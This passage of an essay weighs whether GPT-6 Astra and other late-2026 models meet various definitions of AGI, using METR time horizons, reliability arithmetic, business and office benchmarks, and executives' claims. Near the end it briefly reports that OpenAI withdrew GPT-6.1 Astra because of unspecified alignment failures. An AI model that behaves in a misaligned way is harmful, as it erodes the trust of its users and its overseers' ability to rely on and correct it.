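The first five horizons come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran Anthropic's first shop, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The last figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

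The longest horizons are very uncertain. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

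Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon considerably. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR measured in May, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, but its 80% horizon was only about 4 hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length. A curve of this type that passes through both points has a simple formula,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + t/16),

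where *t* is the human time in hours. The formula gives 94% for a one-hour task and 29% for a forty-hour one. It reaches 99% only for tasks of about ten minutes. That last number is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that people learn nothing about reliable performance from a 50% standard. This matters less when results are easy to check, because an agent can try several times and a computer can pick out a success. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, but real attempts aren't independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results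 on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the last group. They also aren't an option for some business decisions, since a shopkeeper can't place the same order five times and keep the best outcome.

### The same measure on ordinary work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are unlike much ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had already described: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes carry a penalty. A shop, by contrast, has suppliers and customers, limited cash, and mistakes that cost money.

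AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents at OpenAI were succeeding about half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, while Astra was managing tasks of about a week on METR's measure. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to serve models to users.

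Part of this gap comes from how METR times people. Its testers are skilled but new to the project, so they take longer than someone who already knows the code. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. But the gap is larger than that. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. These are 41 and 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizons Naam estimated from a general capability score. Even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of three or four times, which could reflect the messiness of real work or errors in the estimated horizons.

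Open-ended work produced the clearest failures. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index.

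### How small errors add up

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If it also repairs nine errors out of ten, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps without an uncorrected error is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Over 3,000 steps, the length of a short Vending-Bench run, that chance falls to about 5%.

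Agents finish the simulated year with a profit, so most of their errors can't be fatal to the vending business. Overpaying for a crate of drinks, for example, doesn't bankrupt it. But nothing marks the payment as a mistake, and a year of such mistakes could account for much of the difference between $11,000 and $63,000. In software and mathematics, one error can ruin the whole result, but a computer will often find it.

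### Did acting come before expert reasoning?

In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026). AI was therefore contributing to mathematics at the highest level before any agent had publicly turned $100,000 into $1 million.

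The same order appears within a single model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* adds that it scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, because each test's designers choose how hard to make it. But few people could attempt the mathematics problems, while many operate computers and do office work for a living. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a similar contrast in GPT-6.2 Astra, which can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what its user wanted.

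In early 2026, months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, agents were already completing software tasks that take people many hours, so skill at acting did not simply come after skill at mathematics. The proof was also a huge piece of formal code.

The order seems to depend more on whether a computer can check the work than on whether the work involves acting. Developers can use automatic checks to train models on mathematics and programming, and agents can use them to find their own mistakes. But a shop's owner may wait months to learn whether a product was a good idea, and may never learn which decision made it fail. Newsroom America reports the same problem with choosing a new research direction, which involves very little action in the world.

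The evidence from real businesses is thin and somewhat old. Anthropic's shop ran on models from 2025, and any experiment that lasts months will lag behind the latest release. Companies and researchers have also had less reason to publish accounts of AI-run businesses than scores on standard tests. Current models might run a shop much better than Claudius did, so the delay between models reasoning like experts and running a business competently may be shorter than it looks.

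Even so, these results make it hard to treat ACI as a stage that AI reaches on the way to expert reasoning. ACI could still arrive before AGI, because AGI, as Suleyman's glossary defines it, must surpass the smartest people at every cognitive skill. But a system could then reach the "middle" stage after helping to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, and running an ordinary business could be among the last skills it acquired.

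## One model judged by each definition

GPT-6 Astra makes a good test case for these definitions because two prominent executives called it AGI within days of its release.

### What Brockman and Huang said

At the launch briefing on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman said he thought OpenAI was "there" but left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves", The Next Web reports. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's official account gave benchmark scores and didn't use the term "AGI".

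In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman also recalls imagining a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but says "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thinks the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports him saying that AGI had come in bits and pieces. That account may well be accurate, but it makes his claim hard to refute, because a poor result for any one model wouldn't count against it.

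On 6 September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", in reply to the head of the company that built the data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

In March, Huang said AGI had already arrived, using a definition suggested by the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Fortune (2026). Under that definition, AGI is an AI able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. In August he called the milestone senseless, TechSpot reports. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang's September post didn't mention the $1 billion company and that nobody has shown that Astra could build one.

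The AGI Society examined both statements on 10 September and found no definition, test or threshold in either. News reports supplied OpenAI's definition for Brockman, but worded it differently. The Next Web described systems "generally smarter than humans". Forlini wrote of doing *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people, while Business Standard quoted the charter, which refers to *most* such work. A system that outperformed people at 60% of economically valuable work could meet the charter's definition but fall far short of Forlini's.

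### The published results

The AGI Society then collected the evidence on Astra. The comparisons below come from OpenAI's launch page.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
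| AutomationBench | Workflows with several steps | 41.4% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic questions | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7), Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5 (62.1). Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its overall ability should probably call those three models AGI too.

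Several proposed tests of AGI have no result for Astra. The AGI Society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain. OpenAI's launch results don't include Nilsson's employment test or Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra has no published score on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index or Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, and no recorded attempt at the Modern Turing Test. Most definitions based on work or human abilities require this kind of evidence.

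### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The Society's list also includes a bet from December 2024 between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text.
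3. Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or with a non-expert's guidance.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
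8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and both men agreed that this would be strong evidence of generality. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may tailor a system to each task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. The bet leaves out physical tasks.

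On launch day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. A few days later, according to Business Today, he said that Astra met one or two. The last task is plausibly one of them, since OpenAI used Astra to put a major new proof into checkable form. But the bet's amended rules require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

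Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. That is a fair objection to using the list as a minimum standard for AGI. Roytburg presents it as a way of making the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, but hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Marcus and Brundage agreed only on what success would show, not that failure would rule out AGI.

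The threshold also makes writing ability matter a lot, because an AI that fails the book and screenplay tasks has to pass all eight of the others. In late November, Mowshowitz still thought AI was remarkably bad at writing.

### Crediting the right system

Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society warns against treating abilities spread across several systems as if one system had them all.

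This matters because generality means that one system can do many things. If a company could pool its models' achievements, a chess program, a translator and a protein-structure predictor would together count as quite general, although none could do the others' work. Astra should get credit for the formalisation, which is impressive in itself, and for its own contributions to mathematics. For example, it helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

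The same rule applies to failures. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he spent three hours "babysitting" an AI while it moved his old playlists to another music service. He was using GPT-5.6, so his experience is weak evidence about Astra.

### The verdicts

An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the published evidence rather than taken from a named evaluator.

| Definition | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | Main evidence | What is missing |
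|---|---|---|---|
| Success across environments (Legg and Hutter) | None possible* | Strong results in games, mathematics and computer use | A computable score and a pass mark |
| Learning efficiency (ARC Prize) | Progress, but not shown to be AGI | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of game levels | Open-ended tasks; a full score in the standard harness |
| Comparison with skilled adults (Levels of AGI) | At least Emerging, possibly Competent* | High scores in many fields | An agreed task list and human scores |
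| Comparison with one educated adult (ten abilities) | Probably not yet* | Much stronger than GPT-5, which scored 57% | A score for Astra; a decision on whether notes count as memory |
| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown* | 59.3% on office tasks, 41.4% on workflows | Comparison with workers across most of the economy |
| Artificial capable intelligence | Definition met for some software work; test not passed* | Software tasks that take people about a week | A business that makes the money legally |
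| Graded agency | Clearly an agent, with fairly high autonomy* | Operates software over many steps | A published profile on any of the scales |

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It tested about 500 members of the public on its games, and Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the people who completed them. But ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in its standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn to do. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less, which counting moves in a game can't test.

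How Astra scores on the ten abilities depends partly on what counts as memory. In Codex, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills and search earlier parts of its work. Brockman told Stratechery that whether memory sits in the model's weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the system can learn and adapt. Morris and colleagues' principle of judging what a system does, rather than how it does it, supports his view. If a user asks what they said yesterday, an answer from notes is as useful as any other. It's less clear that notes can preserve a skill that took long practice to acquire.

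Astra's autonomy depends on its settings. In the typical arrangement OpenAI describes, Astra can ask a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes reasonable assumptions about routine matters and waits for approval of consequential decisions. This is close to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user acts mainly as an approver.

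Forrester, a research and advisory firm, is one of the few organisations to classify Astra as AGI using written criteria. In 2025 it defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. It now says Astra has reached the first of four stages, "competent AGI". However, that stage only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system could therefore reach the first stage without being autonomous or working across domains, both of which Forrester's general definition requires.

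Astra more clearly fails to meet definitions based on impact. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should raise real interest rates by about one point. If investors expected the 20–30% annual growth required by Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI, real rates would be far higher. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Roytburg reports that Astra's release added little. This evidence reflects investors' expectations, which could be wrong.

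### Later models

By mid-November, the strongest public models were GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They were level on Epoch's capability index, and Fable was three points ahead on Artificial Analysis's, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. OpenAI had withdrawn an earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment failures, according to *AI #188*. A withdrawn model could still be AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition, because they count what a system could do even if nobody is allowed to use it.

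These models strengthen the case on performance but don't change any verdict to a clear yes. They still have no total score for the ten abilities and no recorded pass on the Modern Turing Test. The evidence on paid work is now slightly more negative, because both models fell short in Epoch's trial on its own staff's work. Epoch is one small organisation with unusual jobs, so its trial can't settle a question about most of the economy.

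Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Levent Alpoge is surely a discovery of the calibre Marcus and Brundage had in mind. But it may not meet their condition of little or no human involvement, and it counts towards Claude's record rather than Astra's.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon matters mainly for its price. It launched with results close to those of the leading models at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra. Most definitions of AGI don't include price, but high-level machine intelligence requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A lower price helps meet the cost requirement but doesn't show that the model can do every task.

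### Where the definitions agree and disagree

Under any of these definitions, one can say that Astra is far from narrow and can act as an agent. A perfect score on one benchmark is not enough to meet any of them. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

Some of the disagreement is about whose performance a model should match. ARC Prize compares Astra with members of the public, Levels of AGI compares it with skilled adults, and the hardest Marcus–Brundage tasks compare it with prizewinners. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. He meant this as a limitation, but he has spent decades in AI research, and a machine that could do everything he can would meet many definitions of AGI.

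The same model can look fully capable to a mathematician and unreliable to an office manager because they judge it on different tasks. A definition that counts physical work would add whole occupations that OpenAI's launch results don't cover.

People also disagree about how reliable a system must be. OpenAI's launch tables give each model's highest score across effort settings, and METR's estimate of a week-long horizon assumes a 50% chance of success. Marcus and Brundage ask for code that is *reliably* free of bugs. A research team that can check ten attempts and keep the best may be satisfied with a model that a payroll department couldn't use.

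The rest of the disagreement comes from how much help each definition allows. Forrester's first stage permits close supervision, whereas Suleyman's definition permits very little. Marcus and Brundage set demanding tasks but allow weeks of expert preparation for each task. A system that needed all of that preparation could win Brundage his bet and still be a slow learner by Chollet's definition.
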